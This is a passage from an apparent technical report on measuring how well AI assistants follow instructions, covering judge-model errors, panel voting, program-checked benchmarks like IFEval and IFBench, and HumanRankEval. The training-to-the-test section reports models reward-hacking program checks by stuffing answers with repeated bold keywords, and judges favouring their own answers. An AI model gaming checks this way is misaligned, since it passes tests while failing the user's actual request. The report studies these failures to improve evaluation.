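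Averaging alone could produce most of this effect. Suppose the criteria explain 10% of the variance in single verdicts and the other 90% is random noise. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the variance of the noise by 500, so the criteria now explain

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/500) = 98%

A tidy ranking is therefore not suspicious by itself. But averaging doesn't remove unexplained variance that is systematic, such as variance from a judge's preference for one model's tone, and a ranking distorted by it looks just as tidy.

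A ranking can also hide cycles. Suppose assistant A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60%, and C beats A on 60%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same strength, so it wrongly predicts that each pair is evenly matched. Arena-Hard can't detect such a cycle because it compares each model only with the baseline.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Suppose a judge decides whether answers comply with an instruction. Let b be the share of an assistant's answers that really comply, p the probability that the judge passes a compliant answer, and q the probability that it catches a violation. The judge passes compliant answers and the violations it misses, so the assistant's score is

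score = p·b + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Let p be 0.95 and q be 0.60, and compare two assistants whose true compliance is 80% and 90%:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 84%

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 89.5%

The judge's mistakes shrink the gap from ten points to 5.5 by adding four points to the weaker assistant's score and taking half a point from the stronger one's. The judge multiplies every true gap by p + q − 1, which is 0.55 here. A developer needs about three times as many prompts to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

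If p and q are known and are the same for both assistants, solving the equation for b recovers the true compliance:

b = (score − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

For the weaker assistant this gives (0.84 − 0.40)/0.55 = 80%, and for the stronger one (0.895 − 0.40)/0.55 = 90%.

In practice, a developer has to estimate q from human labels, which may include few violations. If people label 100 of the weaker assistant's answers, they will find about 20 violations, and the estimate of q will have a standard error of 0.11. An estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.6 would lower the corrected compliance to 76%, and an estimate of 0.7 would raise it to 83%.

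The correction can still work well with enough labels. AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models that judged whether pieces of feedback were valid. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, all 14 recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but accepted too much invalid feedback. The group then estimated each judge's p and q from five human-labelled data sets. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that the largest error in the corrected scores was 1.2%, about half the largest error from the best method of combining all 14 judges.

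The correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between assistants. Imagine a third assistant that also complies 80% of the time but words its answers so smoothly that the judge catches only 40% of its violations. It scores

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 88%

The usual correction, with q at 0.60, gives the third assistant an estimated compliance rate of (0.88 − 0.40)/0.55 = 87%. It then looks almost as good as the assistant that complies 90% of the time, although it is no better than the first.

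There is good evidence that a judge's error rates depend on whose answers it is grading. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with expert human labels on more than 5,000 answers, using a method that separates a judge's bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers, and those of related models, higher than the quality justified. A developer can estimate both error rates, p and q, separately for each assistant, but this takes more labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in the estimate of a model's score and lets them vary between groups of answers, which helps if the answers are grouped by whatever makes the judge err.

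A judge's errors can reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for a judge that uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One assistant gets the same 80 right and ten more, and another gets the 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, an assistant earns a mark only when it is wrong too. The first assistant therefore scores 90 and the second 85, although their true scores are 90 and 95. When Llama-3-70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, their order changed considerably.

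This is a risk for any judge that writes its own solution before grading, as Arena-Hard's judge does. It matters less for explicit constraints, because a judge can check, for example, the number of bullets in a medical answer without knowing medicine.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out such distortions. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with agreement r can misstate an assistant's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. If r is 85% for two assistants, the judge could overrate one by 15 points and underrate the other by 15, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. To guarantee the order of assistants a point or two apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%. This is the worst case, in which all of a judge's mistakes about an assistant go in the same direction. Real mistakes usually cancel in part, but percentage agreement doesn't show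 how much.

### Adding a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids having to assume anything about p and q. The developer has the judge score a large number of answers and has people label a small random sample, which the judge also scores. The estimate of the assistant's compliance is

mean judge score on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human label − judge score) on the labelled answers

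Suppose the judge passes 88% of 10,000 answers from the third assistant. On another 200 of its answers, the judge passes 177 and people pass 161, so the judge's pass rate is eight points too high. The estimate is 88 − 8 = 80%, which is correct. The method works whatever the judge's errors are, because it measures their net effect on this assistant. That effect can differ between assistants, so each one needs its own human labels.

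Without the judge, the developer could simply report the share that people passed. The judge's scores are worth adding only if they make the estimate more precise. With N judge scores and n human labels, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge score)/N + Var(judge score − human label)/n

Judge scores are cheap, so the developer can make N large and the first term almost disappears. The second is small if the judge and the people usually agree. If they often disagree, the estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. The usual solution is to take a weighted average of the two estimates. With the best weight and a very large N, n human labels are worth

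n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For the first assistant, with 80% compliance and a judge that catches 60% of violations, ρ² is 0.36, so 100 labels do the work of 156. For the third assistant, whose violations the judge catches only 40% of the time, they do the work of 123.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores. This limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who often have no better model to use as a judge.

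The theorem assumes that each answer either passes or fails, the human labels are correct, the labelled answers are a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased. The basic version also assumes that the judge gives only a pass or a fail, but a slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

For instruction following, the condition compares the judge's accuracy with the share of answers that comply. A judge that passes every answer is right exactly as often as the assistant complies, so the limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than this one. In MCJudgeBench, only three of the eleven judge settings were more accurate than a judge that passes every answer.

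Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 100 answers break the instruction, and the judge rejects all ten along with ten good answers. It is right 90% of the time, the same as the constant judge, which accepts every answer. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, ρ², is 0.44, so using the judge with 100 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 180 human labels alone. When 90% of answers comply, no judge with 90% accuracy can have a higher ρ².

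Stronger judges can exceed the limit, but their advantage shrinks as assistants improve. These are the savings with an excellent judge that passes 98% of compliant answers and catches 90% of violations:

| True compliance | 100 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|
| 80% | 468 |
| 95% | 259 |
| 98% | 172 |

In the last row, violations are so rare that most of the ones the judge reports are false alarms. Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench are consistent with these results. Savings rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

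A developer who tests each assistant on a separate random sample needs about 900 human labels per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 85% compliance. Halving that number would still leave 450 labels to collect for each assistant.

Judges can still be useful despite the theorem. Halving the cost of expert labels is a real benefit, and a developer who only wants to notice a sudden drop in quality may tolerate some bias. A weak assistant can also be an accurate judge, because checking an instruction can be much easier than following it. For example, a model that often writes one bullet too many may still count the bullets in someone else's answer reliably. A judge's usefulness depends on its accuracy as a grader, which a checklist or a reference answer may raise.

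### Panels of judges with shared errors

A panel of language-model judges is one possible substitute for human labels, which can be expensive. If the judges are right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far this holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

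Three of the tasks were about how short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled every item. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two answers is better and has fixed labels. Kohli recorded each judge's errors on 1,000 items per task, and calculated the average correlation φ between the errors of two judges. A formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent judges to which a panel of k is equivalent:

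n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the first task, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. The other tasks gave between 1.99 and 2.48. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The accuracy of the panel shows the consequences:

| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if errors were independent |
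|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Two judges from the same model family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, so choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less similar. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking judges for reasoning before the verdict made their errors more similar. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items but were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

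Many of the short texts are ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the judges' errors were at least as similar on RewardBench. A fairer criticism is that a developer needs human labels to identify the best single judge. On MNLI, the panel scored higher than the nine judges' average of 67.5%, so without labels it is a reasonable alternative to picking a judge at random, as long as it isn't treated as nine separate opinions.

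Asking the same judge repeatedly improves accuracy even less. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from one judge on each LLMBar pair and took the majority verdict. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors in repeated votes was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models.

Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Kohli tried one method of this kind, which closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. More stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap on any task. Weighting can reduce the effect of duplicate votes, but it can't supply the right answer when nearly all the judges are wrong.

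Repeated votes help more when the problem is false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judge models to monitor its assistants for failures of safety, tone and teaching. Real failures were so rare that only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. The company began flagging an answer only when every one of several judge runs flagged it, chose the judge model separately for each check, and softened the grading rules. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and 49% of the remaining flags were correct.

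All 21 of the company's checks still caught every case in a synthetic set of extreme failures. The three changes were made together, so it's unclear how much the repeated votes contributed. Requiring unanimity and softening the rules also make it easier to miss mild failures, which a test of extreme failures won't reveal. That trade-off is sensible for a company looking for serious incidents among millions of messages, but less suitable for a developer who wants to know how often an assistant exceeds a bullet-point limit by one.

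### When a judge can replace a person

After calculations like these, a developer must still decide whether a judge is good enough to use. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The developer sets one person aside, checks whether that person's labels or the judge's are closer to the others' labels, and repeats this for each person. The judge gets some allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if, with that allowance, it matches or beats at least half of the people.

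The procedure also produces a score, the average advantage probability, which is the chance that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's. This score is easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.6, because there is no agreement on whether 0.6 is a pass or a fail.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting methods on ten data sets, and nine of the data sets had at least one combination that passed. This is encouraging, but with so many combinations, a judge may pass partly by luck. A developer who tries several should therefore confirm the winner on new labels.

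Imbalanced labels are a more serious problem for instruction following. On MCJudgeBench's constraints, a judge that always outputs "yes" is right 85% of the time, and a careful person might be right 92% of the time. With a ten-point allowance and enough examples, the constant judge could pass the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for imbalanced labels, which developers checking constraints should probably use.

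A judge can grade consistently and still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges by having each give 300 answers a grade out of 100, three times per answer. Llama-3-8B repeated the same grade all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their grades correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average grades of nine people, who agreed closely with each other. Llama's grades were also 23 points too high on average, and more runs would not have corrected this error.

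Stronger judges would surely do better, especially since the answers came from a very weak model and often had flaws that people could easily see.

### Google's audit guidance

Some of this advice has reached ordinary developers. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises a three-part method for auditing LM judges that Google published in October 2026. Google advises developers to check whether a judge gives the same output the same score on repeated runs, and to compare its verdicts with those of human experts using measures that correct for chance. It also advises them to use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models grading the same output.

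The comparison with experts is the most valuable part. Repeated runs can expose vague grading rules, but Tiwari's judges would have passed that check easily. Using a separate judge for each criterion is meant to stop good formatting from raising the accuracy score, which is a reasonable response to the overlap that Feuer and colleagues found. The advice on using two models is weaker. Google suggests that agreement between them can help teams notice when grading gets worse, without immediate human review. Disagreement is a useful warning because at least one judge must be wrong, but Kohli's unanimous errors show that agreement is weak evidence that the judges are right.

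A judge could also pass the whole audit and still be unfair to one of two assistants. The judge that catches 60% of the first assistant's violations and 40% of the third's may be perfectly stable, and a second model may share its bias toward smooth wording. If the developer pools equal numbers of human labels from both assistants, the judge's kappa is 0.51, about the same as between the pairs of physicians who graded the Japanese version of HealthBench. Yet the judge scores the first assistant at 84% and the third at 88%, although the two comply equally often. Only comparing the judge with human labels separately for each assistant would reveal the error.

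## Program checks and human-ranked answers as substitutes for a judge

A developer can avoid a judge's errors by scoring answers without one. A short program can check some constraints. HumanRankEval uses answers that people have already ranked, and the tested model doesn't have to write anything. Researchers have also tried keeping the judge but giving it a human-written answer for comparison, to make its task easier.

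### How IFEval scores an answer

The best-known program-checked test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types. Two of the types, an exact number of bullet points and a list of forbidden words, resemble constraints in the antibiotics request. Others set a minimum word count, require capitals throughout or ban commas. The researchers wrote the prompts by attaching randomly chosen constraints to simple tasks. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and checked every prompt by hand.

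IFEval reports instruction-level accuracy, the share of all constraints that the answers meet, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. It calculates both with strict and loose scoring. Strict scoring runs the program on the answer as written, which can fail an answer over a harmless detail. If a request says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the check fails because of the asterisks that mark bold text. Loose scoring therefore makes eight versions of the answer, one for each combination of removing or keeping the asterisks, the first line and the last line. A constraint passes if any of the eight versions meets it.

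Suppose a prompt asks about antibiotics and requires three bullets, no mention of "penicillin" and the closing words "Ask your doctor." The assistant writes three bullets, but it mentions penicillin in one of them and puts the closing words in bold. Another prompt asks for a poem in lowercase. The assistant writes the poem in lowercase but opens its response with the line "Sure, here it is:".

| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
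|---|---|---|
| Three bullets | met | met |
| No "penicillin" | broken | broken |
| Closing words | broken | met |
| Lowercase | broken | met |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 25% | 75% |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0% | 50% |

Loose scoring can also pass answers that it should fail. The castle answer has four bullets, but deleting its first or last line leaves three, so it would meet the bullet limit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with word limits and recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one. The choice made little difference to their totals. GPT-4 fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

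The main advantage of program checks over a judge is repeatability. OpenAI has withdrawn the versions of GPT-4 that several checklist benchmarks, including InFoBench, specified as their judge. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) had to use a newer model as the judge for these benchmarks, so its scores on them are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. For IFEval, it could still use the official program.

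### What a program can check in the antibiotics request

A program could attempt all four requirements of the antibiotics request, with varying success:

| Requirement | Possible check | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three bullets | Count the lines that start with a bullet mark | Fails three points numbered 1 to 3 |
| Names no drug | Search for names on a list | Misses a brand that is not on the list |
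| Suits a ten-year-old | Measure the length of words and sentences | Passes short but obscure words, such as "lysis" |
| Explains why antibiotics don't cure colds | Look for "virus" and "bacteria" | Passes "a virus is a kind of bacteria" |

The mistakes in the first two rows are fairly easy to fix. A programmer can lengthen the list of drugs, and IFEval's prompts specify which bullet mark to use. The other two checks measure something that is only correlated with what the user wants, and no small correction will make word length measure whether a child understands.

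Program-checked tests therefore mostly cover the surface of an answer. According to *LIFT* (2026), neither IFEval nor its successor IFBench has constraints on content, and all their constraints apply to the whole answer, so they include nothing like "mention viruses only in the last bullet". In *Harness-IF* (2026), which tests whether coding agents obey a project's rules, programs alone could settle only 13.3% of the verdicts, and the rest involved a judge. That share may be even smaller in ordinary conversation, since one would expect programs to do well at checking software.

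### Training to the test

A small set of constraint types is also easy to train for. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that some models with only 2 billion parameters score above 80% on IFEval. They built IFBench to test whether models can also follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 new constraint types, such as writing two statements for every question, and 300 prompts based on unreleased messages from real users. People checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

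Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they have learned its particular constraints rather than the general skill. The low scores alone don't prove this, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints, but one of their training experiments is better evidence. They trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each answer that passed the program's check, and varied the numbers in the constraints. For example, a model might practise with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range from the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range. If they had learned to keep to any sentence limit, the change of range should have made little difference.

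Some of the skill does carry over. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench:

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for passing program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Also rewarded for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

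The model gained a substantial 19 points on IFBench, but its AlpacaEval score, which comes from a language-model judge, fell by 12. A model can pass the checks and still give a useless answer. For example, one prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model filled its answer with the keywords, repeated over and over in bold.

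To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model, trained to predict people's preferences. An answer that passed the program's check earned an extra point if the second model rated it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

GPT-4.1 also rated how well answers served the original request, with the constraints removed from the prompt. The trained model's answers got lower ratings than the untrained model's. This is weaker evidence of harm, because an answer that obeys an odd constraint will look odd to a judge that isn't shown the constraint. AlpacaEval's prompts don't have this problem.

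*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used IFBench's prompts to compare training on program checks alone with a corrected method, CALIF. Across 1,500 comparisons of answers from five model configurations, CALIF had a win rate of 78.1%, counting ties as half. A developer who looks only at whether answers pass the checks can't tell how well those answers do the task.

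IFBench also became outdated quickly. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that built it, explained why Artificial Analysis included it in its overall index. Artificial Analysis dropped it the next month.

### Several constraints over a conversation

Newer program-checked tests are harder because they combine constraints and spread them over several turns. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places one to three of IFBench's constraints in conversations with four to ten user turns. The tested model writes only the last reply, which must meet every constraint. To exclude impossible tasks, the researchers kept a conversation only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

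The best of the 14 tested models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of the 1,245 tasks, and the average across models was 25.1%. Models did considerably better when they could reason before answering. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, but its replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

The average success rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, so each additional constraint cut it by about two fifths. The drop would be steeper if successes were independent. Models met individual constraints at most 40% of the time on average, which would give

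0.40² = 16% for two constraints and 0.40³ = 6% for three.

Successes therefore cluster, probably because some models are better at everything and some constraints are easier. The filter also removed the most difficult combinations.

Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those from the last one, and success did not fall as conversations grew from four turns to ten, so forgetting was not the main problem. Xu and colleagues point out that longer conversations may differ, since accuracy declined over 50 turns on another benchmark, SEQUOR.

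A multi-turn test isn't necessarily harder than a single request. In IFBench's multi-turn version, the user first gets an ordinary answer and then asks the model to rewrite it to meet a constraint. One of the models Pyatkin and colleagues trained, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 71.7% on this version and 45.9% when a single request included both the task and the constraint. Rewriting is presumably easier because the content is already there.

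Some of IFBench's constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text, are rare in real use, so these low scores don't show that the best assistants fail half of ordinary requests. Xu and colleagues also tested more typical requirements, such as keeping to a persona or a scope, mostly with a language-model judge. The models met 90.6% of these requirements, compared with 37.5% of the program-checked constraints. The two parts of their benchmark ranked the models similarly (Spearman correlation 0.92), but changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average.

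### HumanRankEval: testing a model on answers people have ranked

A program can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, but thousands of people do this by voting on question-and-answer websites. HumanRankEval, by Gritta and colleagues, uses their votes. It contains 7,000 questions from Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow, 500 on each of 14 topics or groups of topics, including Python, physics, statistics and English. Each question comes with its four highest-rated human-written answers. HumanRankEval requires at least 40 votes per question and five per answer, and excludes answers with the same number of votes. The questions collected over 700,000 votes.

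The tested model generates nothing. The scorer feeds it a question followed by one of the answers, and records how probable the model finds each token of that answer. The answer's score is

score(a) = (1 / C_a) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of a)

where C_a is the answer's length in characters and the sum covers all its tokens. An answer of 400 characters with a total log-likelihood of −208 scores −208/400 = −0.52. Gritta and colleagues correct for length by dividing by characters instead of tokens, because models split text into tokens in different ways.

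If the model's expectations match people's preferences, answers with more votes should get higher scores. Suppose four answers to a question have these votes and scores:

| Answer | Votes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | −0.52 |
| B | 60 | −0.50 |
| C | 30 | −0.58 |
| D | 15 | −0.61 |

The mean is 56.25 votes and a score of −0.5525. The products of the paired deviations from these means add up to 5.36, and the square roots of the two sums of squared deviations are 80.4 and 0.0887, so the Pearson correlation is

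r = 5.36 / (80.4 × 0.0887) = 0.75

The model ranks A and B in the wrong order. Swapping their scores would put all four in the right order but raise r only to 0.92, because the votes double at each step while the scores don't. A model's result on HumanRankEval is the average of r over all 7,000 questions.

The method takes little compute because the model only has to process 28,000 answers, without a judge. Its results correlated at 0.96 with Arena's human votes, a higher correlation than MT-Bench or the Open LLM Leaderboard achieved.

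Gritta and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. HumanRankEval usually showed a clear improvement. Camel-5B, for example, scored much higher than Palmyra-5B, the model it came from. The knowledge-based Open LLM Leaderboard understated the effect, ranking the untuned Llama 2 13B above the smaller but tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B. HumanRankEval reversed that order. Across the pretrained and tuned models in this comparison, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.3.

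This is good evidence that knowledge tests miss something that instruction tuning changes, but weaker evidence that HumanRankEval measures that change correctly. The researchers cite Arena ratings to support its ranking of the two Llama models, but their comparison with Arena covers only tuned models, so it can't show whether people would prefer the tuned 7B model to the untuned 13B one.

### How far HumanRankEval can be trusted

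The correlation of 0.96 is uncertain. It falls to 0.85 with Spearman's correlation instead of Pearson's. Gritta and colleagues reasonably argue that Pearson suits continuous scores better, but they also cite its closer match with Arena as a reason for choosing it, which makes the match a less independent test of the method. The comparison also includes only a few models, none with more than 16 billion parameters. With ten models, a correlation of 0.96 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.84 to 0.99, which includes the figures for both MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard.

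Developers can't run the test on a closed model unless its provider reveals the probabilities the model assigns to a given text. The researchers left out all proprietary models for this reason. Developers can still use the test on their own models during training, which is its intended purpose.

A more basic objection is that recognising a good answer is different from writing one. A model may assign a fairly high probability to an expert's explanation and still write a muddled one itself, or ignore part of the request. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea by comparing pairs of models that had answered the same request. It checked whether people preferred the answer from the model that assigned a higher probability to a human-written answer. They did so only 50.3% of the time, while picking at random agreed with them 48.2% of the time.

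This result means that probabilities are a poor guide to which of two models has answered a particular request better. It doesn't refute HumanRankEval, which compares four answers within one model and averages over thousands of questions.

The method also barely lowers an answer's score for breaking a constraint outright. Suppose the ban on naming drugs makes the word "penicillin" in the castle answer 150 times less probable under the model than it would otherwise be. This lowers the answer's total log-likelihood by ln 150, or about 5. Because the score is averaged over roughly 400 characters, it drops by only about 0.01, half the gap between A and B in the example above.

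Older answers on these websites have had more time to collect votes, and, as on Arena, a vote mixes qualities that the test can't separate. The test is also almost entirely in English and covers only single questions, so it doesn't measure how an assistant uses earlier turns.

Finally, models may have trained on the same websites. Gritta and colleagues advise developers to remove the test's questions from their training data, but they argue that serious contamination is unlikely because it would have inflated some models' scores more than others' and weakened the close match with Arena. That argument doesn't rule out contamination that affected all the models about equally.

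### Giving the judge a human-written answer

Lyu and colleagues also used human-written answers, but as references for a judge. They collected 438 requests of 11 types, from brainstorming to extracting facts from a text, each with an answer written by a person. For every request, they paired answers from four models with one from Llama 3.1 405B. Four people chose the better answer in each pair without seeing the human-written one. The researchers compared each judge's choice with the majority choice of three of the four people, and averaged the agreement over the four possible groups of three. They measured the remaining person's agreement with each group's majority in the same way.

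| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no reference | 59.4% |
| GPT-4, with reference | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no reference | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with reference | 67.9% |
| Best method for each type of request | 69.4% |
| Another person | 67.0% |

References raised agreement by only two or three points overall, and slightly lowered it for the smallest Llama judge. The effect varied more by type of request. With a reference, Llama 70B's agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text and from 66.8% to 73.8% on reasoning about numerical data. It fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming, where a good list of ideas can look nothing like the reference. Each type has only about 160 pairs on average, so small differences may be due to chance.

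The best combined method used a judge without a reference answer for some task types, a judge with a reference answer for others, and similarity to the human-written answer for open questions and fact checking. Its 69.4% figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the method for each task type using the same data they measured it on.

The similarity measure also produces odd scores in the finished benchmark of 4,258 requests. gpt4all-13b-snoozy, an old and weak model, beats or ties with Llama 405B often enough to score 90.2% on open questions, although it scores only 9.9% overall. Mistral Large, one of the best models in the ranking, scores 58.8% on the same questions. This is probably because the human-written answers are brief and the measure rewards models that also answer briefly. People in the study preferred the shorter answer to open questions 61.6% of the time,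 but not nearly this strongly.

Human-written answers work better as references for a judge than as competitors to a model's answers. When Lyu and colleagues had language-model judges choose directly between human-written and model-written answers, every judge strongly preferred the model-written ones. But the judges agreed with people more when given human-written answers as references than when given GPT-4 Turbo's.

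### When a reference matters most

Lyu and colleagues measured general preference, while *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reference answers help a judge recognise correct answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

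They then gave judges pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. These are the values of Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's choices and the human verdicts, depending on whether GPT-4o had been able to answer the question itself:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | GPT-4o had answered correctly | GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

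A human-written reference helps a judge much more on questions it can't answer correctly than on those it can, where the benefit is small. Using the judge's own solution as the reference, as Arena-Hard does, makes its grading worse on questions it gets wrong. The other four judges also agreed much better with people on hard questions when they had a human-written reference. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with such references than GPT-4o could without them.

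The reference has to be correct, however. Krumdick and colleagues edited some human-written solutions to reach wrong results. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with correct human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered ones. The researchers also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers MT-Bench supplied for its questions, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

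Good references take a long time to write. Writing and checking each finance question with its solution took about an hour, so the set of 160 represents about a month of full-time work for one person. It is faster to have a model write the references and people verify them. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for human-written ones. But people still have to write the references that the model gets wrong, which are the ones a judge needs most. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a judge favours its own answers more strongly when it also wrote the reference.

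For the antibiotics request, a correct reference would help a judge reject the claim that colds come from bacteria in thick armour. It would help less in choosing between the castle answer and the plain one, since both are correct. If the reference were a plain explanation in three bullets, the judge might mark the castle answer down for its fourth bullet, or simply for mentioning a castle.

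## Studies of assistants in conversation with people

Judges, checklists and programs mostly grade replies to fully written requests, but people often leave out details at first. A parent might type "why won't antibiotics help my son's cold" and add only later that he is ten, that the answer should be three bullet points for the fridge, and that it shouldn't name any drugs. The assistant has to notice what is missing, accept corrections and still keep to three bullets several messages later. The result also depends on the parent, because the assistant can't write for a ten-year-old unless the parent mentions his age. Program-checked conversations test whether an assistant still follows an early constraint, but they follow a script. To study how assistants handle missing details and corrections, and how users affect the result, researchers need people or a substitute for them.

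### The same questions with and without a user

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured how a model's score on a knowledge benchmark changes when a person asks it the questions. They took 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios, after removing faulty ones, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, without being told which model it was. On those nine, some workers used the chatbot straight away, while others first tried each question themselves. Workers had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. They earned $5 plus ten cents per correct answer.

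The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times without a user. When the model could reply only with a letter, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. When it could answer freely, the difference was 10 points, so about half of the 21-point gap came from the answer format.

The rest of the gap could still mislead a developer. Answering freely on its own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and by 5 if they tried the question first. The models' scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, whereas we would expect around 0.9 if asking through a user made no difference.

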